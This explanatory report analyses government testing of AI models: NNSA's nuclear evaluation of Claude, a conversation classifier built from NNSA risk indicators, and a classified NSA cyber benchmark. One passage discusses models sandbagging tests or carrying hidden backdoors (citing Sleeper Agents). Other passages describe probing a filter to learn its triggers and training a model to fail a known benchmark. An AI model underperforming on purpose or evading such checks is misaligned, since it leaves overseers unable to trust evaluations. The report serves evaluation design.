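Weak security at the companies also strengthens the case for testing a model as a thief could run it, without refusals or filters. Anything NNSA tells a company about its findings may end up on computers that a foreign state can break into, which is a reason to tell the company only what it needs to fix the problem.

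### Whether the tested model is the released one

NNSA wanted to know whether people could misuse Claude, so its results are most useful if it tested the same model that Anthropic offered to the public. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has described how NNSA checked this. Axios reported that Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon to prepare Claude for government use, which could range from copying a file to retraining the model.

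The model tested could well differ from the one ordinary users get, because Anthropic makes different models for classified networks. Anthropic says it developed one line, Claude Gov, with feedback from national security agencies to better handle classified information, important languages and cybersecurity data. These models are also less likely to refuse requests that Anthropic prohibits for civilians, such as help with military operations. Anthropic announced Claude Gov after NNSA's pilot had ended, so NNSA probably tested something closer to the commercial model. A later test on a classified network could easily use Claude Gov because it is already installed there. The results might overstate what an ordinary user can get, because Claude Gov refuses less, and its extra training might also have changed what it knows.

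NNSA could compare the two versions by asking both the same unclassified questions. As Anthropic explains in its complaint, a model samples its words from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question in different ways. A tester therefore has to ask many questions many times and compare the patterns. Turning off the random sampling helps, although differences in hardware and software can still change a few words. Even if the versions match closely on harmless questions, that is weak evidence that they would match on dangerous ones, where they are most likely to differ. A cryptographic fingerprint of each file would show whether the weights were identical, but NNSA would still need some assurance that the public service was running the same file.

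The same weights can also be used in different products. The public version of a model comes with hidden instructions, filters that block some questions and answers, and often tools. Anthropic's complaint describes configurations in which Claude retrieves information, navigates websites, and writes and runs code. On a network without an internet connection, Claude can't search the web, so a test there may understate what it could do for a member of the public who has it search online. A test without the company's filters may overstate it. NNSA could reduce the first error by giving the model a stored library of public documents, and the second by installing the filters, but neither NNSA nor Anthropic has mentioned doing either.

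Custody of the model also determines how long a result stays valid. A company can change a model on its own servers in the middle of a test, perhaps without telling the tester. A sealed copy stays the same until someone installs a new one, so NNSA would know that all its results came from the same model. But the sealed copy can fall behind the public version. The models that Axios named in NNSA's tests date from 2024, and by February 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. NNSA could infer little from a clean result for the old models about what information the new ones contain.

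Tests of refusals go out of date faster than tests of knowledge. A model's knowledge stays largely fixed until someone trains it further or gives it new tools, but its refusals can change overnight if the company adjusts a filter or somebody publishes a new way around one. The AI Now Institute argues that attackers can bypass any guardrail, because researchers have repeatedly built attacks that transfer from one model to another. That may be too pessimistic about filters that a company monitors and updates. But an agency that can run only one careful test a year should probably use it to measure the model's knowledge, with refusals removed, and test refusals with cheaper methods that it can repeat often.

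### The questions and how to mark them

NNSA has not published its questions or said what types it used. A test of whether a model helps with nuclear weapons would probably cover its recall of facts, its ability to correct errors, its help with tasks that take several steps, and how much it adds beyond what an ordinary search engine provides.

Recall is the easiest to test, because a computer can mark short answers against a key and the agency can put the same questions to each new model. As a reason for caution, AI Now Institute cites work by Suhana Bedi and colleagues in which small changes to the wording of medical questions cut models' accuracy by up to 38%. The institute takes this to mean that the models were exploiting patterns in their training data. Classified questions avoid part of this problem, since the test is unlikely to be in a model's training data, but NNSA would still do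 well to ask each question in several wordings.

In a test of error correction, the tester gives the model a flawed plan or calculation and asks what is wrong with it. This skill may matter more than recall to a state that already has scientists but is stuck on a technical problem. The tester also needs some examples without flaws, because a model that finds fault with everything is useless even though it flags every real error. The useful measure is how much more often the model objects to flawed examples than to sound ones. These questions are particularly sensitive because a realistic mistake shows where weapons programmes go wrong.

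Long tasks are the hardest to score. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the user recognises every mistake and asks the model to redo the step once, its success rate rises to 99% per step and about 90% for the whole task. The same model is therefore much more dangerous when the user can check its work. Testers have to decide beforehand whether to play a lone amateur or a government physicist, and the result applies only to that kind of user.

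The comparison with a search engine measures what the model adds. If a person could find the same answer online in ten minutes, the model has saved them ten minutes. Ideally, one group would attempt a task with the model and another with only a search engine, and experts would mark the results without knowing which group produced them. Secrecy complicates this too, because typing a classified question into a public search engine reveals it to the search company. NNSA would need to store a copy of part of the web inside the classified environment or rely on its experts' judgment of what is already public. Judging each fact separately would also miss anything the model contributes by combining facts, which is the kind of contribution the government argued Morland's article had made.

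Knowledge of classified information can change a mark from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a model repeats a claim found in every public account, an outside physicist will mark it correct, but a weapons designer may know that the claim is wrong and would mislead anyone who used it. When the model departs from the public accounts, the physicist may mark down an answer that only the designer recognises as right, and therefore more dangerous.

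With a classified answer key, graders can also judge how much an error matters. Some mistakes would ruin a project, some would delay it by a month, and a competent team would correct others without noticing. A simple percentage score counts them all equally. AI Now Institute also cites a study by Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI in which GPT-4o and Claude, both now old models, scored below 50% on factual questions with a single verifiable answer. A model that was wrong half the time could still help a team that knew which answers to discard, so NNSA's experts would have to judge both whether an answer was true and what a particular user could do with it.

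Experts can also misjudge fluent text. The AI Now Institute warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other sources, and argues that even people with advanced nuclear expertise struggle to find subtle errors in convincing text. Its argument concerns safety documents for reactors, but someone marking a long answer about weapons has the same difficulty. Scores would be more reliable if two experts marked independently and some of the answers were written by humans. However, cleared weapons designers are scarce, and marking takes time from their other work.

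### What a clean result can mean

NNSA hasn't disclosed its findings, but even if Claude gave no dangerous answers, that wouldn't show that its safeguards work. Khlaaf told WIRED that Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon is both a magic trick and security theater. According to AI Now Institute's summary of her argument, a language model can't do better than the data it learned from, so a filter that stops Claude from revealing nuclear secrets is pointless if it never saw any. The same objection applies to the test, because a model that has nothing to reveal will pass however poor its safeguards are.

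Khlaaf is right that a clean result can't by itself show that the safeguards work, because Claude may not know enough to give dangerous help. Either explanation would be good news for NNSA, which wants to know whether people can get such help from Claude. But the reason matters when Anthropic releases the next model. Safeguards that work may carry over to it, while the next round of training may add the missing knowledge.

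The best reply to Khlaaf is that a model may produce secrets that were not in its training data. Phillips and Hansen, both amateurs, worked out a good deal about bombs from public sources. This doesn't prove that their designs would have worked or that Claude 3 Sonnet could have done the same, but a model trained on far more physics than either of them had read might well make some of the same deductions. NNSA can find out whether it does by testing it, while knowing what was in the training data wouldn't settle the question.

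It's also hard to be sure what a model was trained on. The AI Now Institute says commercial models lack traceability and draw on unknown data sources. If so, nobody can rule out that those sources included sensitive documents. Anthropic's staff could search the training data for words such as "plutonium", but without a clearance they could not reliably tell a secret document from an amateur's guess.

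Khlaaf's objection is a good argument against treating a clean result as proof of safe design, but not against running the test. NNSA could address much of it by testing the same model with and without its refusals. If the model gives dangerous answers only when the refusals are removed, the refusals are blocking those answers. If it gives none in either case, the more likely explanation is that it lacks the knowledge, provided that the testers asked good questions.

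A weapons designer knows what to ask but may not know how to get the best out of a language model, which can depend on giving it examples, letting it work through a problem at length, or trying again after a failure. Anthropic's engineers know how to do this but mostly can't see the questions. Some may be able to help, since Anthropic's complaint says the government has consistently given its staff the security clearances they need for classified work. The complaint doesn't say whether any of these clearances allow access to Restricted Data. If no one at Anthropic has that access, its engineers could train NNSA's staff on harmless problems of similar difficulty, then leave them to apply the techniques to the classified questions. NNSA could also mix in hard questions from the open literature whose answers the model ought to know. If the model fails those as well as the classified ones, the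 questioning is probably at fault.

A model might also do badly on purpose. The company could have trained it to fail on certain subjects during tests, or the model could recognise a test and hold back without anyone intending it. AI Now Institute points to *Sleeper Agents*, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until they met a trigger. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. The experiment shows that someone could build such a model but provides no evidence that Anthropic did, and the company would have had little reason to, since it had volunteered for the tests and planned to use the results.

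Unintended underperformance is harder to dismiss in newer models. A network without internet access and expert questions about nuclear weapons look nothing like ordinary use, so a capable model could infer that it was being tested. NNSA could look for signs of this, such as a model doing much worse on classified questions than on public ones of the same difficulty, though matching the difficulty takes judgment. Training the model briefly on some correct answers may bring out abilities it was withholding, but the tester would have to use unclassified answers or accept that the trained copy can never leave the classified environment.

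### How much 300 clean trials would show

Even if the questions are good and the model performs at its full ability, a test that finds no dangerous answers can't show that the model never gives them. NNSA hasn't said how many questions it asked. With 300 questions, for example, a model with an independent 1% chance of giving a dangerous answer to each one would still pass about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%).

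The tester finds the upper bound at 95% confidence by setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*. With 300 trials the bound is 0.99%.

| Independent trials with no dangerous answer | Upper bound on the rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true rate could be anywhere from zero to just under the bound. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. Someone who asks 100 independent questions of a model with a 1% rate has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, though they may not recognise it among the rest. A company that can detect and ban people who keep asking can tolerate a higher rate than one whose model weights have been stolen.

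The trials are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose the 300 consist of 30 questions in ten wordings each. If the model gives the same result for every wording of a question, the tester effectively has only 30 trials, and the bound rises to 9.5%. If the results match only some of the time, the bound is in between. Imperfect marking also raises the bound. If the experts recognise only 80% of dangerous answers, a bound of 0.99% becomes about 1.2%.

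The bound also assumes that the questions are a random sample of the questions that matter. Red teamers choose their questions differently, following up whatever looks promising and dropping what doesn't. If a skilled person searches for 300 turns and finds nothing, this may be more reassuring than the same result from 300 random questions, but the formula no longer applies. The bound covers only the types of question that were asked. If all 300 tested recall, the result would put no limit on how often the model could correct a mistake in someone's design.

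## Turning classified findings into an unclassified filter

After its classified tests of Claude, NNSA had to release information that Anthropic's uncleared engineers could use. It gave the company a summary of its results and later the risk indicators, which Anthropic used to build a filter for Claude's conversations.

### What NNSA tells the company

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic says that it relies on NNSA to test for nuclear and radiological risk and does not run its own tests. Anthropic doesn't publish NNSA's results and apparently sees little of the detail. To protect nuclear information, NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company. Anthropic explains neither term. A metric might be the share of questions Claude answered correctly, and guidance might be advice to strengthen its refusals on some subject. Anthropic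 used the same wording in its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 and added a link to its announcement of the filter.

Both cards date the formal partnership to February 2024, but Anthropic elsewhere gives the date as April. The two sides may have signed an agreement in February and started testing in April.

Anthropic is much more open about biology. The Claude 4 card describes a trial in which people with only basic internet resources scored 25% on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, while people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic also published the level of improvement that would have worried it, and biosecurity specialists from Deloitte gave the company a detailed report on their own red teaming. For nuclear weapons, the card has no score or threshold and doesn't name the version of Claude that NNSA tested.

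Anthropic's own safety thresholds also covered nuclear weapons. In November 2025 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 was below its CBRN-4 threshold, which concerns giving a moderately resourced state substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The tests it described in support were about biology. The nuclear part of the conclusion must have depended on what NNSA told the company, and nobody outside the two organisations can check it.

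Anthropic says in the Claude 4 card that it gives its complete assessment, including sensitive results withheld from the public, to its external red teamers and to the partners who test models before release. If NNSA is among them, it learns far more about Anthropic's tests than it tells Anthropic about its own.

Nuclear risk is less prominent in Anthropic's cards from 2026. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. In May, Anthropic summarised its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.8 as covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. Its July summary for Claude Opus 5 refers to chemical and biological (CB) thresholds, where older thresholds were called CBRN. Anthropic may only have redrawn its thresholds, so this is weak evidence about whether NNSA still tests Claude.

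### The risk indicators

A high-level metric can show that a company has a problem, but it doesn't help the company find the relevant conversations. NNSA's risk indicators were meant to help with this. According to Anthropic, they separate possible weapons development from harmless discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published the list, so outsiders don't know whether it is a page of topics or a long set of detailed descriptions.

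NNSA could write such a list without disclosing secrets because a filter only has to recognise what the user is trying to do, while someone grading Claude's answers to weapons questions has to know the right answers. For example, a reader can distinguish a question about how a reactor makes electricity from one about how to hide plutonium production from inspectors, without knowing whether any method of hiding it would work. NNSA could therefore describe the worrying requests and leave out the answers.

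A filter built this way can't measure how dangerous Claude's reply was, so it treats a user who received nonsense the same as one who received a correct design. It can still find people looking for help with a weapon, even if Khlaaf is right that Claude has no nuclear secrets to give them.

### Building the classifier without real conversations

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as harmful or benign, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic has not said whether it trained a new model for this or gave an existing model the indicators as instructions, though Axios reports that it used the material for training as well as testing.

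Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on synthetic data, meaning made-up prompts. A company would normally use past conversations that experts had labelled, but Anthropic could not show NNSA its users' conversations, and NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified ones. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of synthetic prompts at more than 300. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle.

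| What crossed between them | From | What the other side could learn |
|---|---|---|
| High-level metrics and guidance | NNSA | Roughly how Claude did in the classified tests |
| Risk indicators | NNSA | Which kinds of conversation worry the agency |
| Example prompts | NNSA | What such a conversation might look like |
| Synthetic prompts and the classifier's scores | Anthropic | How the classifier behaves, but nothing about real users |
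| Feedback on the scores | NNSA | Where the agency draws the line in particular cases |

The indicators and examples together go beyond the "high-level metrics and guidance" mentioned in the system cards, unless Anthropic counts them as guidance. The exchange worked because the synthetic prompts contained neither users' private conversations nor classified information. No user had typed them, and NNSA had presumably made sure that its examples were safe to share.

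Synthetic prompts may not resemble what people really ask. Anthropic generated them from NNSA's examples, so they probably share those examples' style and subjects. A real proliferator might use vague language, divide a project into innocent-looking questions or pose as a student. The test would show little about such users unless some of the prompts imitated them.

NNSA could reduce this problem by running a copy of the classifier inside the classified environment, on its red teamers' conversations with Claude. The conversations would stay there, and only an overall score would need to leave. Neither party has described doing this. Anthropic would have to hand over the classifier, but it had already been willing to put Claude itself in that environment.

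### What the test scores imply

Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. The company didn't state how many prompts were harmful, but these three figures are enough to work it out. If *h* is the harmful share, the overall accuracy is

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962

so *h* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. Of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been harmful and only about 80 benign.

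The caption to Anthropic's chart of the results supports this reading. It describes accuracy as the proportion of all labels that were correct, with every benign exchange and almost 95% of the harmful ones labelled correctly. The percentages also fit FedScoop's count. For example, if 231 of 316 prompts were harmful and the classifier missed 12 of them, it would have correctly labelled 94.8% of the harmful prompts and 96.2% of all prompts, after rounding. These counts are a reconstruction, and other totals fit too.

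The classifier flagged none of about 80 benign prompts, but by the formula in the previous section, its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 4%. The rate could be higher if many of the prompts were variations on a few examples. The test was too small to establish that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, though Anthropic took the result to suggest this.

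The detection rate is more certain because it is based on more prompts. The classifier missed 12 of 231, so its true miss rate is probably between 3% and 9%, at least for prompts like those in the test. But Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier after seeing its results on the same prompts, which would inflate the measured detection rate. Anthropic has not said whether the final figures came from a new set of prompts.

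A 5% miss rate matters less if a flag prompts an investigation of the user than if the filter only blocks single messages. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one past the filter, but almost no chance of getting all of them past it. Anthropic describes the classifier as part of its system for identifying misuse, which suggests that it looks at users as well as messages. A careful user could still spread the attempts over several accounts.

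### How many flags would be right

The 96% accuracy in Anthropic's announcement is a poor guide to how the classifier performs on real traffic, where harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is more useful to the staff who review flags.

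Anthropic has not published what share of the classifier's flags are correct or how many harmful conversations it finds, so the following figures are assumptions. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, ten million conversations include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier catches about 95 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones, that adds about 10,000 false flags, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. That share depends heavily on the false-positive rate.

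| False-positive rate | Wrong flags per 10 million conversations | Right flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 95 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Anthropic's test produced no false alarms in about 80 benign prompts, which is consistent with every one of these rows. Showing at 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1% would have required about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. Showing that it was below 0.001% would have required about 300,000, far more than NNSA's experts could check by hand.

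The first two rows are probably too pessimistic for Claude's traffic as a whole. Most people ask Claude about subjects such as computer code or travel plans, which a nuclear classifier should almost never flag. If only one conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear subjects and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of those, it would make about 100 wrong flags in ten million conversations, and about half its flags would be right. Even if it wrongly flagged 3.7% of the nuclear conversations, about a fifth of its flags would be right. The classifier could be useful in practice, but the published test doesn't show whether it is.

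### Claude's real traffic

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, when it was already running on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to the company's other safeguards. However accurate the classifier was, it would miss harmful conversations in the rest of the traffic. If it checked a tenth of all conversations, for instance, it would catch fewer than a tenth of the harmful ones.

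The classifier soon raised false alarms in real conversations, which it had not done in the synthetic test. It flagged people who were only discussing the news during what Anthropic calls "recent events in the Middle East". Anthropic didn't name the events, but they were probably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The news gave many people an innocent reason to ask about enrichment and bombs, and the synthetic prompts had apparently not prepared the classifier for such questions.

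A second step in Anthropic's system corrected these mistakes. The system reviews several flagged conversations together, which the company calls hierarchical summarisation. One question about how close a country is to a bomb may look suspicious by itself, but hundreds of similar questions in the same week look like interest in the news. If this second step cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones (both numbers are again assumptions), the 10,000 wrong flags in the earlier example would fall to 100 and the 95 right ones to about 85. Almost half of the remaining flags would be right.

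The second step could also make mistakes. Someone working on a weapon might ask about it during a news event, and the system could clear that conversation along with the harmless ones. Anthropic reports that the step correctly cleared the discussions of current events, but doesn't report whether it ever cleared a harmful conversation.

Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier works outside the original test came by accident. Some of its red teamers were trying out deliberately concerning prompts in their routine work, unaware that the company had switched the classifier on, and it flagged their prompts. Because they didn't know about it, they can't have chosen prompts to suit or evade it, which makes this a fairer test than the synthetic one. But Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts they tried or whether the classifier missed any. The red teamers were also trying to look suspicious,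 which a real proliferator would avoid.

Anthropic says real traffic was "more complex and surprising" than the test data but the classifier still performed well. It gives no figures for this and doesn't mention catching any outside user seeking help with a weapon. If such users are rare, a few months of partial monitoring might not have found any.

### What the list and the filter give away

NNSA made the indicators safe enough to share with Anthropic, but they still reveal which subjects worry the agency. A foreign weapons programme that obtained the list of indicators could see which kinds of question to avoid. It could also look for routes to a weapon that the list leaves out, though NNSA might have either overlooked such a route or considered it too sensitive to mention. The list is now presumably on Anthropic's computers, which are less secure than NNSA's.

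Someone without the list could learn part of it by asking Claude questions and watching for a reaction. This would be easy if the classifier blocked each harmful question immediately. Anthropic describes its classifier as monitoring traffic, so a user may notice nothing until much later, if at all. Checking only part of the traffic also makes probing harder, because a question that draws no reaction may never have reached the classifier. Delayed reactions and partial checking also make the filter worse at stopping a single dangerous answer.

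NNSA's feedback during the development cycle also revealed information, because each corrected label taught Anthropic a little more about where the agency draws the line. A later section discusses how to measure such leaks. The risk is greater if a prompt contains a technical claim, because an expert who labels the prompt harmful may seem to confirm the claim. NNSA's staff would need to label such a prompt by its subject and purpose, regardless of whether the claim is true.

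The agency can limit the leak by keeping the indicators broad or by adding subjects it doesn't care about, but either would cause more false alarms. It probably can't give a company a precise filter without also revealing fairly precisely what the filter is for.

Still, this leak is probably small compared with disclosing a weapon design. Governments already publish long lists of export-controlled nuclear equipment and materials, so a foreign programme knows a good deal about what they watch. The indicators would do more harm if they revealed an unusual technique or a particular country's mistakes, and NNSA had the chance to leave such things out.

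### Other companies and the filter in 2026

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose other members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. This may be true of the software, but a company that wanted the same assurance would also need NNSA's permission to use the indicators and some of its experts' time to check the labels. Anthropic said developers could use the method "in partnership with NNSA". A filter also doesn't help a company that publishes its model's weights, because people who run their own copies can leave it out.

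Public documents don't show that any other company has adopted the method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published five months after Anthropic's announcement, links to Anthropic's work but mentions classifiers only as an option for companies. It doesn't report that any member has received NNSA's list or built a filter from it. A company might have built one without announcing it, to avoid alerting attackers.

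The Forum has mostly worked on a different problem, the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials. At workshops it held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, experts pointed out how hard it is to assess weapons risks without highly classified information. The Forum avoided this difficulty by considering instead whether AI could help someone steal material for a bomb or sabotage a nuclear plant, for example by piecing together the plant's layout from public sources. It also plans to develop tests that need no classified information.

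The Frontier Model Forum defends this choice with much the same argument as OpenAI, that a would-be bomb-maker's main obstacle is getting the material. A filter for weapons questions could miss someone trying to get that material, since they could ask about a plant's fences and guard shifts without mentioning a weapon. A company that wanted to catch both kinds of question would probably need two filters, and only the weapons filter depends on NNSA's classified knowledge.

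The Frontier Model Forum also can't publish a detailed blueprint without spreading the information that NNSA wanted to contain. Its page on this work, *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats can create "information and attention hazards", meaning that they can give people dangerous knowledge or draw their attention to a danger. The Forum will release material only after experts have reviewed it. Members could share the indicators privately, but each new copy would be another that spies could steal.

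It is also unclear whether Anthropic still uses the classifier. The link in its November 2025 system card suggests that the company still stood by the work three months after the announcement. Anthropic hasn't publicly reported withdrawing the classifier, extending it to all of Claude's traffic or updating the indicators. The government's break with the company in February 2026 would not have forced Anthropic to switch the classifier off, because the classifier runs on Anthropic's own computers and needs no classified information. But without NNSA, Anthropic would have no one with classified knowledge to check new indicators or labels, and the classifier would gradually fall behind the models and the ways people try to misuse them.

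## The NSA's classified cyber benchmark

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It is secret for different reasons than the tests of nuclear knowledge. Only people with clearances can mark a model's answers about weapon design, whereas anyone can see whether a model has broken into a test computer. AI companies therefore measure cyber capability themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. But they can't work out alone how much capability the government considers too much, because the pass mark is classified under Executive Order 14409.

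### What the order sets up

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for using it. CISA, not to be confused with CAISI, helps protect civilian networks.

The benchmark, a set of tasks with a scoring method, has to measure "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also have to determine the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn its model's score without learning the threshold.

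Trump assigned "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director (the President's adviser on cybersecurity), the head of CISA and others. The phrase is ambiguous. It follows a clause about determining the threshold, so on a strict reading the Director sets the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* gives the more common reading, that the Director decides which models are above it, though he may well do both.

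Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The partners would include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The public may get the model later than the partners, or never, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

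Under Biden's 2024 memorandum, NNSA's 30 days began only once it had the model. Trump's 30 days end on a release date that the company chooses, so any time spent moving the model to secure computers probably reduces the time for testing. Since the access applies only to covered models, the NSA would presumably need to examine the model briefly, or see the company's own test results, before the period begins.

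The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These requirements correspond closely to the host's secrets described earlier, but Trump left their content to the framework. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company that wanted a remedy for a leak would have to rely on a separate contract or other laws.

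Trump added that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licences, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer therefore breaks no rule in the order by releasing a model that scores above the threshold, or by never submitting its model. The designation only determines which models the government asks to see early.

The order would not cover a model that could explain how to build a warhead but was poor at hacking. It doesn't mention nuclear weapons or name the Energy Department, although the three agencies can coordinate with others "as appropriate".

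### What NSPM-11 adds

Three days later Trump signed the companion memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the NSA and the Energy Department more work on AI. According to the White House text, both agencies were to help plan secure computing facilities by early September 2026. By early October they were to set up the partnerships to protect companies' AI technology, in which the government may also share threat intelligence and help vet employees. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center.

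The Energy Department also has to develop ways of applying AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in research. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard test methods by early October for review "prior to publication, where appropriate", so some of the methods may become public even though the benchmark will not.

The NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies were also to start sharing data and AI models across their secure networks for work they have in common, which could worry a company that lends out its model. This applies to models the agencies use, and nothing suggests that it includes models they receive for testing. But once a test copy is on a government network, only the terms of the loan and technical controls keep it from being shared too.

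### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August 2026 that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to see it. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

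| Part of the system | Status | Who is likely to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and scoring | Classified | Cleared officials |
| Threshold | Classified | Cleared officials, and any developers they choose to tell |
| A model's result | Officials may share it "as appropriate" | The NSA, and perhaps the developer |
| Framework | Unclassified but unpublished | Companies that the White House briefed |
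| Choice of trusted partners | Unpublished | Unclear, even to some allied governments |

The White House went through the framework with companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists attendees including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Parts of the framework soon leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. If the report is accurate, this definition is broader than the one in the order, which refers only to cyber capability. It is unclear how the two fit together.

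During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. The framework would also limit employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets "employees" as the company's own staff, who often use a new model internally before its release. If that is right, a company that submitted a model could lose up to a month of internal use, which is a considerable loss for a voluntary test. The restriction would make more sense if it applied only to the government's copy.

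Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This partly solves a problem NNSA faced with Claude, which was that the tested model might differ from the one the public gets. But it also leaves a company little time to correct a serious problem, especially if it has already announced a release date.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that it doesn't restrict them after release. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The same is true of any system that depends on a developer's cooperation, but the NSA can still download an open model after its release and run the same benchmark without asking anyone.

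The exclusion is harder to defend for American developers of open models. A test before release is more valuable for an open model, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A company can still withdraw a closed model if a later test finds something alarming. Nolan also reports that some developers of open models worry the exclusion will lead customers to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

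### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in late August 2026, "We want access to all the models." He didn't name the companies the NSA was talking to or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. According to Defense One, "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, installing it on government computers, or receiving it for security tests of classified networks. Kosiba's remarks don't show that companies had started submitting models under the framework.

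The NSA also has its own uses for the hacking ability that makes a model dangerous in public hands. According to Defense One, the New York Times reported in August that the agency was experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos. It was using them to test the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well they could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

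This complicates the agency's position as an inspector. A weapons laboratory that tests Claude's nuclear knowledge already knows how to build a bomb and gains little from a model that knows it too. The NSA, however, might gain a new tool, and it would benefit if the public release came later. There's no public evidence that it has delayed a model for this reason. Still, a company would want the terms on "use" to state whether the NSA may exploit what it learns during a test, such as a newly discovered software flaw, and outsiders can't check whether the terms do so.

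The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises two more concerns for companies. Government reviewers may ask probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results, and federal systems that collect sensitive details about many companies' models could attract spies. The Service adds that Trump provided no new money and did not make clear what resources the benchmark would need.

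### The case for secrecy

A published test loses value because developers can train their models on its tasks, deliberately or by accident. A model then scores well on those tasks without being equally good at others. Inflated scores are the worry for most benchmarks, but a company may prefer a low score on this one because a high score brings extra scrutiny. If the company knew the tasks, it could train its model to fail them while leaving most of the model's hacking ability intact, and if it knew the threshold, it could aim for a score just below it.

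Publishing the tasks could also disclose what the NSA knows. If they involve software flaws that the manufacturer hasn't fixed, publication would let attackers exploit those flaws. Even without such flaws, the choice of tasks would suggest which attacks the agency can carry out or defend against. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a critic of the order, grants in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

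These are strong reasons for hiding the tasks but weaker reasons for hiding the threshold. The NSA could describe the threshold in general terms, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. This would help developers plan and reveal little. A company could still aim below the threshold, but only by making its model less capable at the thing the government worries about, which is a good outcome. A precise score is more sensitive, because a developer could aim for it without reducing the danger much.

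The threshold may leak anyway. Each time the NSA tells a company whether a model is covered, the company can compare the answer with its own test results and narrow down where the threshold is. Asking for nearly finished models slows this, since a company has far fewer of those than of early versions.

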